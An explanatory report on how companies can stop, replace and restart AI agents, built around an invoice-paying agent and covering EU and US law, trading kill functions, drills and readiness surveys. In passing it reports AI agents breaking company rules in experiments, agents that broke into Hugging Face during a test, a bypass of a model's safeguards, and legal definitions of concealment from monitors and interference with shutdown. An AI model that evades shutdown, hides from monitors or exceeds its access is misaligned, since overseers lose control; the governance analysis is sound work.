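Holding all 30 payments delays about 27 correct ones, but the chance to save 3,000 euros justifies the delay. If these 30 are the last of the 108 payments from the two-hour fault, the bank has already completed the other 78, and about eight of those are wrong. Steps 5 to 7 also apply to them but are less likely to succeed because the recipients have had the money longer.

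### Keeping the work going

While the agent is out of service, a person or another system has to do its urgent work. If each invoice takes two minutes, one person can pay only half of the day's 600 invoices by hand, so the company needs a list sorted by due date that staff can open without the agent.

Simpler software can take over much of the rest. A fixed program could pay only invoices that match an existing order and an account already on file, and leave the others to staff. It would not misread an account number as the agent might, although it could not interpret unusual invoices. If the supplier file caused the original fault, the program would repeat it, so staff should check the file before switching the program on. For fraud screening, a fixed rule that holds large payments from new senders would be cruder than an AI system but much better than no check.

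Perez argues for fallbacks that do not depend on AI. This argument is strongest where one model supports several processes, because a second agent built on the same model may fail at the same time. Staff need to practice a manual fallback regularly, partly so that they notice if they have lost access to the banking software. Chabria adds in American Banker that a bank's plan should name who informs the regulator and the customers.

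### When the provider withdraws the model

A company may need its fallback even when its agent works perfectly, because the provider may withdraw the underlying model. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after receiving a US government order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models remained available.

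The programmer Simon Willison (2026) sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute to record what a customer saw. The model last answered just before 9:58 pm, and at 9:59 pm it returned an error message recommending an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Willison had four and a half hours between the order and the cut-off, but a company not following the news would have learned of the withdrawal from the error. Such an error is an unplanned stop for an agent halfway through processing an invoice.

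A harness can switch to a second model when the first stops answering, so that work continues. But the replacement may break company rules far more often, as the office-task experiments showed. An automatic switch is reasonable for drafting letters, but for payments the company should pause, settle the unfinished items and use only a replacement that it has already tested with the same tools and limits.

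Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days when it was withdrawn, so few companies can have built important processes on it. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would be far more disruptive. Fable 5 stayed unavailable for more than 18 days, much longer than most companies could postpone their invoices.

### Conditions for a restart

Before restarting an agent, a company should find the cause of the fault and test the fix, then restore access in stages. The return of Fable 5 roughly followed this pattern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed their report and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks certain requests. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and US government researchers tested the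 new safeguards. Mythos 5 returned first, to selected US organisations, and Fable 5 followed for all users on 1 July.

Anthropic disputed that the fault justified withdrawing the model, so the case is better evidence of how to restore a system than of how to repair a serious failure. The restored model also had a new classifier that blocked more harmless requests during routine programming and passed them to Opus 4.8. A deployer whose agent had worked well in early June therefore needed to test it again in July.

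For the invoice agent, the cause might be a damaged supplier file, a new invoice layout or a recent change to its instructions. If the instructions are the cause, the company should return to a saved earlier version. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) found that restoring a saved copy brought back an agent's earlier behaviour, but having software write new instructions to reverse the change, without access to the old ones, did not.

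The company can test the fix by rerunning the 108 invoices from the two-hour fault with the payment tool disconnected. If the account numbers are correct, it can reopen with a clerk approving every payment. Fifty correct payments in a row would practically rule out the old fault, since an agent that still misdirected 10% of payments would have only a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 correct payments in a row and ten hours of a clerk's time. Even a 1% error rate would misdirect about 5,400 euros a day once the 540 daily payments went out without approval again, so the company should keep the automatic comparison with the supplier file after the clerk stops checking.

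## What laws, standards and published company codes require

No AI law yet requires the invoice company to be able to stop its payment agent. The European Union has passed rules requiring a stop mechanism for some AI systems, but it postponed them in July 2026, and they would not cover an agent that pays suppliers. A bill is pending in the US Congress. The most specific requirement comes from an older field, algorithmic trading, where investment firms in the EU have had to maintain a "kill functionality" since 2018.

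### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives separate duties to the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it override or reverse its output, and intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a low-stakes task needs less than a full stop.

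The provider of a high-risk AI system can build intervention and stop controls into it where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. As Perez explains, the instructions for use must describe them. A company that buys a high-risk agent should therefore be able to look up how to stop it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but lets them organise their own staff. Under such a rule, the invoice company could name only the finance manager, and the clerk who noticed the fault would still need 25 minutes to reach someone with authority.

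Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on the market. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which helps with working out later what needs to be undone.

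### Which systems the rules cover, and from when

Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first, in Annex III of the Act, covers systems used for certain purposes in eight sensitive areas. *High-risk AI systems*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists these areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The second group, under Annex I, covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as certain medical devices and toys. An agent that screens job applicants belongs to the first group, while one that pays suppliers belongs to neither.

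Annex III systems were due to come under these rules in August 2026, and Annex I products a year later. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the same dates. Under the amendment, Article 14 will not apply directly to machinery, where stop buttons are most familiar. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

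The rules will cover systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company that starts using an agent to screen applicants in November 2027 could therefore run it indefinitely without a stop button, provided that it does not significantly change the design. Companies often give agents new models and tools, so an agent's exemption will depend largely on whether such updates count as significant changes.

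The amending regulation partly attributes the postponement to late technical standards. CEN and CENELEC (2025), two European standards bodies, had adopted special measures to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. A draft on human oversight appeared in August. Its table of contents, in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by DIN, the German standards institute, lists clauses on how quickly people must be able to react, cases where they technically cannot intervene in real time, and moving a system to a safe state. According to DIN, the public could comment until 7 October, so the text may still change. Companies that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to comply with the law, so this document will probably do more than the Act to settle what a stop must achieve. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and Spain's AI agency, AESIA,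 has already published its own on Article 14.

### Who orders a halt, on what evidence, and until when

Perez counts four parties that can halt a high-risk system under the Act: the person overseeing it, the deployer, the provider and the market surveillance authority. The market surveillance authority is the only public body among them, and it does not control the stop button. It can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and a recall can include disabling the system. The company may have up to 15 working days to comply. If the Act covered the invoice agent and the agent kept running that long, it would misdirect 810 payments, worth 810,000 euros.

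The Act sets the order in which these parties must inform one another, but not the order in which they must act, and it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the provider's duties, which it may be less able to carry out because the original supplier may still run the underlying model. The July amendments require the original supplier to disclose known failure modes and give the new provider technical access for testing. That should help the new provider design a way to stop the system, but the new provider still cannot require the supplier to stop it.

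The Act lets the deployer decide whether the evidence of risk justifies suspending use of a system, and the deployer's monitoring follows instructions written by the provider. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger. The duty covers risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so a purely financial loss would not normally oblige a company to suspend use.

The Act does not define a safe state, or specify who may restart a system or what they must show first. The invoice company plans to test its fix and have a clerk approve every payment at first, which is more than the law would require.

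The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This power could already affect ordinary agents, because most of them run on general-purpose language models and enforcement of the rules for these models began in August 2026. Such an order would affect a deployer much as the withdrawal of Fable 5 did.

### Perez's survey of forty instruments

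The EU's rules are incomplete, but most jurisdictions have less. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding stop requirement, meaning that they empower public authorities to order a halt, oblige private parties to carry one out, or require systems to be built so that they can be stopped. Only three of the seven cover stopping a running system.

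| Law | Who can halt the system | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The deployer and the people it assigns | The deployer's own reason to see a risk |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers, who must act themselves, and the competent authority, which can require a suspension | A serious incident |

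The Korean law requires a company to comply with a request to activate an emergency shutdown unless it has good cause not to, but the government can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. A company could therefore receive a valid request to activate a function it does not have.

The other four are a second Korean act, two sets of Chinese measures and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content. These apply to a service or its use. Under the Californian law, for instance, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

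The survey's figure of seven in 40 instruments understates how common stop duties are. Thirteen of the 40 are US state laws that address much the same problem with companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or voluntary commitments, which are not binding by themselves. Counting the chatbot laws once and keeping only national and regional instruments gives seven of 16. The survey also omits laws on existing activities in which companies now use AI, including the trading rules. More significantly, it found no instrument that specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence.

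Perez found no AI-specific federal or state law in the United States that specifies how to stop a running system. Laws in California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law authorizes the office that receives the report to interrupt the model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

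A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create such a power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) that the bill is aimed at systems that can cause catastrophic harm.

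In the sponsor's text of 13 July, the bill applies to companies that offer others access to an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
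- shut the system down

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents are a loss of control, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify that the company had complied, which the EU's law does not provide for.

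A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill sets no conditions for lifting an order, and the EU law does not cover restarts either.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face intrusion in support of the bill. But the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the intrusion began in an internal test. Lawyers could dispute whether that test ended when the agents reached the open internet. If Congress wants the bill to cover such cases, it should state that explicitly in the definition.

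In *The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026), the market research firm IDC also objects that the bill's standard of catastrophic risk is undefined and that its penalties are heavier for smaller vendors. The bill does define the incidents, though "loss of control" is broad enough to leave the Secretary considerable discretion. The revenue threshold exempts small vendors, at least until the department updates the definitions, which it would have to do every year.

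The invoice company would have no duties under the bill because it does not sell access to a model. It could still lose its agent if the department ordered its provider to shut down, which is why TechRepublic mentions concerns about business continuity. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier model, as well as the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

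The bill has not become law. The House referred it to a subcommittee on cybersecurity, and in early October Perez listed Moran as its only cosponsor. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants shutdown powers passed in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress begins in January. If the bill doesn't pass by then, it lapses and someone must reintroduce it.

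### Voluntary guidance from NIST and ISO

For a company outside the high-risk categories, voluntary guidance is more useful than the laws. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Item MANAGE 2.4 recommends having mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use, and assigning responsibility for doing so. This trigger is wider than the EU's because it includes failures that endanger nobody's health, safety or rights, such as the invoice agent paying the wrong account. NIST leaves the thresholds and the time limit to the company.

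ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers stopping AI systems in its guidance on operating them. According to Perez, it recommends a documented plan for managing failures that includes a rollback plan and support for turning features off. An outside auditor can certify a company against the standard, but because this passage is guidance and not a requirement, a supplier's certificate is not evidence that its agent can be stopped.

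The NIST and ISO documents give little detail, but each covers something the AI Act leaves out. NIST links the stop to named responsibilities, and ISO includes rollback. The invoice company could use these as headings for its plan and add its own figures.

### What AI companies have published

Microsoft has published the most explicit position on shutdown. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a September draft code for the company's own models. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement addresses the rule-breaking in the office-task experiments.

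Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even then, a deployer would need a stop mechanism that works even if the model does not comply.

An argument by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applies more directly to deployers. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he wants companies to treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. The comparison fits the invoice agent, which did its damage with permitted tools and valid access, as a dishonest bookkeeper would. Stopping a model mid-task is a demanding standard, because several widely used frameworks let an action take effect after reporting the run as cancelled. Nadella says someone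 must have the authority to stop the model, but each company still has to decide who that is and what evidence they need.

An older Microsoft document, the Responsible AI Standard of 2022, which Perez includes in the survey, is more practical. It requires developers to describe a system's rollback plan and how to turn its features off, including how long each takes to reach every place where the system runs. A deployer could ask any supplier for these times. However, the standard does not clearly require developers to build these functions.

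The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mostly cover decisions made before a model is in use. In certain circumstances, the companies commit to delaying or halting development, or to withholding a model from release. Perez finds no commitment in these policies about stopping a model that is already running. A company that relies on one of these models should therefore check whether its contract includes such a commitment.

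### Kill functions in algorithmic trading

Regulators have been far more specific about trading software. The EU's delegated regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, covers investment firms whose software decides on orders automatically. These firms must be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they are connected to. They must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Compliance staff must have access to the cancellation ("kill") function or be in direct contact at all times with someone who does. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of the triggering event.

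A companion regulation requires trading venues to be able to cancel a firm's unexecuted orders, for example when a technical fault prevents the firm from doing so itself. This allows orders to be stopped at the receiving end, as payments can be blocked at the bank connection.

In the US, the market access rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010 requires brokers to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits. Those controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. The rule relies on automatic limits applied before an order is sent, whereas the EU also requires a way to cancel orders already sent.

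The market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital suffered its loss in 2012, but it did not prevent the loss. The Commission later fined the firm $12 million for breaking the rule, in part because the firm's controls had not kept the faulty orders from reaching the market. Because the rule set a specific duty, it was easier to establish what Knight had failed to do.

Exact rules are easier to write for trading because an unexecuted order is clearly defined, the firm knows which venues it has used, and cancelling an order rarely endangers anyone. The invoice agent is similar enough that the company can adapt the EU rule, so that someone can immediately cancel every payment the bank has not completed and trace each one to the agent that requested it. An agent that sends emails, edits contracts and changes customer records has no single equivalent of an unexecuted order, so a rule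 for it would have to be much longer or much vaguer. The EU rule probably already applies to an agent that trades securities, since it covers automated trading whatever the technology.

### Detailed duties or freedom of design

The main argument for detailed duties is that a company can satisfy a general duty with a stop button that does very little. A control that ends the agent's loop but leaves 27 payments in the queue might satisfy wording such as the AI Act's. Perez's incident study found that agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to be stopped. Perez proposes requiring each party that controls part of an agentic system to maintain the ability to halt that part. Under this proposal, an oversight agency could issue emergency orders to the firms that supply computing power, host models or connect agents to their tools. Each order would state its reasons, set the conditions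 for resuming, and expire unless the agency renewed it.

Voluntary cooperation is a weak substitute for binding obligations when several firms share control. Perez cites the Conficker computer worm, which spread from late 2008. Security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything". Similarly, a deployer whose agent depends on another firm's model, servers and tools can't force that firm to act unless its contracts allow it to.

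One argument for leaving the design to firms is that a safe halt differs from one process to the next, so a rule requiring the same immediate stop for payments and fraud screening would cause damage. Detailed lists also go out of date. Even Perez's list of six places to apply a halt missed the channel that the OpenAI agents used. Compliance is also costly, and according to the EU's amending regulation, the AI Act has been more burdensome than expected. Giving more people the power to order a stop also gives attackers more people to impersonate.

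Not all AI providers oppose legal stop powers. Anthropic contested the order that made it withdraw Fable 5, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its objection, that the government had not published the order's legal basis or evidence, is an argument for more precise law.

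The EU trading rule suggests that a law could state the required result, such as which actions a company must be able to cancel and how fast, and let firms decide how to build it. For agents, a law could also require each company to name who may order a halt and write down its conditions for a restart, while leaving both choices to the company. This seems better than either the AI Act's single phrase about a stop button or a list of technical requirements that the next incident may make outdated.

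How much the law should require also depends on who bears the loss. A company whose agent pays invoices loses its own money when the agent makes a wrong payment, so it has good reason to build a stop mechanism even if the law doesn't require one. If a company's agent wrongly rejects job applicants, the applicants bear most of the harm and may never learn of it, so the company has much less reason to halt the agent while it investigates.

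## Checking whether a company can stop its AI systems in time

The invoice company has to test its stop to know whether it is fast enough. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026) reports that only 12% of professionals in a large poll work for an organisation that documents and regularly tests a process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. ISACA is a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern IT systems.

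A complete check covers an inventory of agents, a named person for each one, a timed drill, a search for work that continued after the stop, and a restoration exercise.

### The inventory and the people on it

For each agent, the inventory should show:

- the accounts and tools it can use
- where its harness runs
- the schedules and events that start it
- the sub-agents it can create
- the systems that queue its work
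- how to stop it, and the date of the last drill

Asking each department to list its AI agents will miss any that nobody there knows about, so it is better to start from the login system. Someone picks 20 active credentials at random, and the IT staff identify the person or program using each one. If two belong to agents that are not on the company's list, the company probably has more unlisted agents.

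Each agent also needs a named person with the authority to stop it, and a deputy. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, argues in an article about banks that companies must settle this authority before an incident. The invoice company can test this arrangement by phoning the named person on a Friday evening. If that person doesn't answer, can't log in from home, or thinks the decision belongs to someone else, the company has found a fault without interrupting the agent.

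### A timed drill

For the drill, the invoice company builds a copy of its payment system with the same harness, sub-agent and half-hourly batches, but connects it to a simulated bank. Staff supervise the copy for a week as if it were live. During that week, an organiser starts changing one account number in ten, without telling staff beforehand when the fault will start or what it will be. If they knew, the drill would measure only how fast they can press the stop button.

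Suppose the drill goes as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent requests the first payment to a wrong account |
| 10:40 | A clerk notices two wrong account numbers |
| 10:48 | The clerk orders a stop |
| 10:50 | The harness reports that the run has ended |
| 11:00 | The payment software sends its half-hourly batch to the simulated bank |

The screen showed the agent as stopped two minutes after the order. But nobody held the batch, so 18 more payments went out at 11:00, about two of them to wrong accounts. Stopping took an hour in total: 40 minutes to notice the fault, eight to decide, and 12 for the stop to take effect. A stop order that also held the batch would have prevented all 18 payments, while a faster harness would have made little difference.

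Munirathinam sent agents a halt order mid-task and took two precautions that also suit a company drill. The order always arrived while the agent still had commands to run, and some runs received no order, to confirm that the agent would otherwise have finished the task. Without such a comparison, a company could conclude that its stop order had worked when the agent had only run out of invoices. Munirathinam also varied when the order arrived. The invoice company could order one stop just before a batch leaves and another just after, because the number of payments at risk differs greatly between the two.

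A drill can also show whether staff keep to a time limit for decisions. In a personal blog post, *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, Goryachev (2026) reports that OpenAI told members of Congress in September that its staff have 30 minutes to verify an alert about a misaligned system. At the invoice company, half an hour of checking while the agent keeps running would cost 2,700 euros.

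A test on a copy can miss faults, because the live system may contain an old script or a forgotten permission that nobody copied. Chabria, the former bank executive, tells American Banker that a kill switch "you haven't tested in production isn't a control". A company can safely do part of this testing on a live payment agent. Pausing the real invoice agent for ten minutes would delay about nine unreviewed payments. Ending the run and revoking the agent's credentials is riskier, so the company should try this on the copy first and have its fallback ready before repeating it on the live system.

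### Looking for work that continued

After stopping the agent, testers look for activity in the systems that receive its work, since the agent's own log may end when the run does. NHIMG, an industry group focused on credentials for software and AI agents, recommends testing for leftover access, such as outdated tokens still held by another agent in the chain, instead of assuming the controls will work cleanly during an incident. An offline device can also receive a revocation late.

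At the invoice company, testers can try each old credential, including the sub-agent's, on a harmless request such as looking up a supplier. They also need to watch the simulated bank until the longest-lived token has expired and the time of the next morning's scheduled run has passed. A drill that begins at 10:00 therefore continues into the next day. If testers stopped watching after an hour, they would miss a forgotten schedule that restarts the agent in the morning.

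The exact time of the order may also matter legally. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a contract scheme in which the document that revokes an agent's authority also determines the legal status of anything the agent attempts afterwards. A company with such a contract would need records showing which payments came before the order and which came after.

### Restoring the data

For the restoration exercise, testers damage the copy's ledger and have staff restore it. The exercise uses only the staff and credentials that would be available after a real stop. Testers then compare the restored ledger with a record the agent could not change. If the ledger should hold 2,000 entries and 1,960 are correct, staff have restored 98% of the data.

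This percentage does not show how important the missing entries are. The 40 missing entries might be minor notes, or they might be every customer payment received since the last backup, in which case the company could send reminders to customers who have already paid. Testers should therefore list what is missing and record how long the work took. They can then restart the agent on the restored data, still connected only to the simulated bank, to check whether it pays any invoice twice.

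### Four measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | From the first faulty action until no further faulty action takes effect | 60 minutes |
| Actions completed after the order | A count from the receiving system's records | 18 payments |
| Share of data restored | Correct records after the restoration, divided by the records that should exist | 98% |
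| False stops | Halts without a real fault, and the correct work they delayed | One in ten fault-free days, with 27 payments delayed |

tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, offers a simple way to turn the delay after the order into money. It multiplies that delay by the rate at which the agent does damage. An agent that makes 50 faulty requests a second at five cents each costs $2.50 for every second the stop takes.

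In the invoice drill, 12 minutes at 5,400 euros an hour comes to 1,080 euros. The expected loss after the stop order is higher, about 1,800 euros, because the batch also contained payments the agent had requested before the order. According to tianpan.co, the formula gives only a minimum, and a company whose agent feeds a queue should also count the actions.

The result of a single drill is a poor predictor of the next one. If four drills take 20, 25, 30 and 140 minutes, the average is 54 minutes, but the slowest drill deserves the most attention. It may have been the only one held in the evening, when nobody with authority to stop the agent was available.

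Companies also need to test for false stops, because a control that halts everything would pass every drill that contains a fault. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* notes that a fast kill switch can disrupt legitimate work. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) benchmarks text meant to halt malicious web agents when they read it, and also tests each text on 250 harmless tasks, where the agent should keep working.

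The benchmark also corrects for agents that refuse the malicious task on their own. If K is the share of all agents that the text halts and R is the share that refuse without it, the corrected success rate is K / (1 − R). For example, if 40 of 100 agents refuse and the text halts 54 of the other 60, the raw rate is 54%, but the corrected rate, which counts only the agents that needed stopping, is 90%. A company should likewise leave out drills in which the agent reported the planted fault and halted before anyone gave an order.

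The invoice company can test for false stops by giving the agent a legitimate but unusual workload, such as a backlog of invoices after a holiday. Even if ten such tests produce no false stops, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%, so the count of false stops over months of ordinary operation is more informative.

### Four surveys of readiness

No survey in 2026 asked companies for all four measures. The closest evidence comes from four surveys about whether people think they could halt an AI system, how well prepared they feel, and whether they have ever withdrawn one. ISACA (2026) asked most directly about speed. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) covers US banks. WRITER (2026) worked with the research firm Workplace Intelligence to survey executives and employees, and Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) covers AI agents that communicate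 with customers.

| Survey | Who answered | What the sponsor sells | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and new technology | Training and credentials, including in AI | 56% do not know how quickly they could halt an AI system |
| Wolters Kluwer | 230 US banking professionals, April 2026 | Compliance software and services | 34% are least prepared in kill-switch protocols |
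| WRITER | 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees, December 2025 to January 2026 | A platform for AI agents | 35% of executives are not very confident they could "pull the plug" on a rogue agent |
| Sinch | 2,527 managers at director level or above, January 2026 | Messaging, voice and email services | 74% of companies with an agent in production have rolled one back or shut one down |

All four sponsors sell something that a worried reader might buy, as do the sponsors of the company surveys of safeguards described earlier. The wording of the questions is a bigger problem here than the sponsors' interests.

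### What ISACA's respondents know

In ISACA's poll, 32% of respondents believe they could halt an AI system within 60 minutes of a security incident, and 7% say it would take longer. But an hour is slow for many agents. Such a delay would cost the invoice company 5,400 euros, and respondents may not have counted the time before anyone notices the fault.

The 56% who do not know include people who would never operate a stop, such as auditors and privacy specialists. A colleague in IT may know, so the figure does not mean that 56% of organisations cannot stop their systems. It is still a bad sign, because an auditor at an organisation that runs timed drills would probably have seen the results.

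ISACA published separate figures for the 681 European respondents, who answered in February. Of these, 59% do not know how quickly they could halt a system, and 21% say they could do it within half an hour. These figures don't support ISACA's inference that in most organisations a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour, because some of the organisations whose respondents don't know may be able to halt one within that time.

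According to ISACA, 39% of all respondents also do not know whether their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Another 12% say their organisation has one and tests it regularly. If both figures come from the same question, about half of the respondents say their organisation either has no such process or does not test it regularly.

Respondents also disagree about who is ultimately responsible if an AI system causes harm. The most common answer was the board or executives (28%), followed by the chief information or technology officer (18%) and the chief information security officer (13%), while 20% did not know. The responsibility ISACA asked about is different from the authority to order a stop. A board can be responsible for the invoice agent's losses, but it could not meet in time to halt the payments. A company can therefore know who is responsible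 and still have nobody on duty with the authority to stop the system.

Among respondents, 36% say people approve most AI actions before they take effect. Another 26% say people review selected decisions afterwards, 11% say people intervene only after an alert, and 20% do not know. The 36% is well below Kiteworks' 59% for human-in-the-loop controls, probably because requiring approval of most actions is a stricter test. The invoice company, for example, would count toward the 59% but not the 36%.

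Only 43% of ISACA's respondents are highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. The restoration exercise tests part of this ability, since staff have to reconstruct what the agent did before they can repair the damage.

### How two figures changed in the retelling

The 72% in American Banker's headline is the sum of two survey answers, not the share of banks without kill switches. Wolters Kluwer asked 230 people which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. Eighty-seven (37.83%) chose regulatory reporting of AI failures, and 79 (34.35%) chose kill-switch protocols.

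The 34% is the share that named the kill switch as the weakest of four areas, not the share of banks without one. A bank with a good kill switch might still name it if the other three areas were stronger, and a bank without one might name regulatory reporting because it was worse at that. The answers therefore don't give even a minimum or maximum for the number of banks that could stop a model. They show that bankers are much more worried about stopping and reporting than about compensating customers and preparing for attacks, which share the remaining 28%.

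The sponsor, Wolters Kluwer (2026), added to the confusion by describing the 34% in its press release as respondents who said that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". Corporate Compliance Insights correctly reports that the combined 72% covers the two areas in which respondents felt least prepared.

WRITER's claim became stronger in a similar way. In the press release, 35% of executives "aren't very confident" that they could stop a rogue agent that was causing financial or reputational damage. WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), a blog post from the same day, says the 35% "couldn't immediately" do so. WRITER's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), the download page for the full report, instead says that 23% of executives "can't stop a rogue agent".

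WRITER's summaries do not explain the difference between the 23% and the 35%, but both could be correct if, for example, 23% of respondents chose the lowest answers on a scale and another 12% chose "somewhat confident". Someone who is somewhat confident may well be able to stop an agent, so the press release does not support the common claim that 35% of companies cannot shut one down.

The executives' confidence would be weak evidence in either case. WRITER's breakdown of the sample lists six departments, including finance, sales and legal, but not IT, so few respondents are likely to have used a stop mechanism. The survey's finding that 36% of executives have no formal plan for supervising agents is more useful, because executives are more likely to know whether a plan exists than how well a technical control works.

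### What a high rollback rate may mean

Sinch asked respondents whether their company had ever rolled back or shut down a deployed agent "due to a governance failure". People can answer a question about past events more reliably than one about what they could do. Here, "rolled back" refers to the agent, not to its data. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), the survey covers only agents used in customer communications, such as chat, email and voice, at companies with at least 1,000 employees.

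The 74% rollback rate applies only to companies that had put an agent into production. Sinch (2026) shortens this to "74% of enterprises" in its press release. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026), an article about the survey, reports that 62% of the companies surveyed had agents in production, so the rollback rate among all of them would be about 46%.

Sinch also breaks the answers down by cause. Leaks of personal or other data account for 30.7%, false statements or harm to the brand for 20.8%, and a lack of records for checking the agent's work for 16.8%. Another 5.9% had a different reason, 22.8% had never withdrawn an agent and 3% did not know. These figures need caution. All six fit a group of exactly 101 people, so the breakdown may cover only a small part of the sample. The accompanying text also gives slightly different percentages for two of the causes.

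Guardrails are the rules and technical limits a company places on its agents. Among companies that describe theirs as fully mature, the share that had withdrawn an agent rises to 81%. Sinch argues that these companies detect faults that others miss because they have better monitoring. Its chief product officer, Daniel Morris, says the most advanced organisations fail no less often than others but see failures sooner.

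That is plausible, but companies with mature guardrails may simply have more agents, which could produce the same result. If each agent had a 13% chance of being withdrawn, a company with ten agents would have a 75% chance of at least one withdrawal, and a company with 12 agents an 81% chance. Two extra agents would therefore explain the whole difference. Sinch's results for financial services fit this explanation, since companies there with more mature guardrails are also further along in deploying agents.

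Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a company that has had to withdraw an agent has good reason to improve its guardrails. Or mature companies may define failure more strictly and withdraw agents that others would leave running.

A high rollback rate is reassuring if companies withdraw agents early, after small faults, and worrying if they do so only after customers' data has leaked. In Sinch's figure, a company that took three weeks to withdraw an agent counts the same as one that halted it within a minute. To tell these cases apart, readers would need the number of withdrawals per agent, the time from fault to withdrawal, and the harm done in between, but Sinch publishes none of these.

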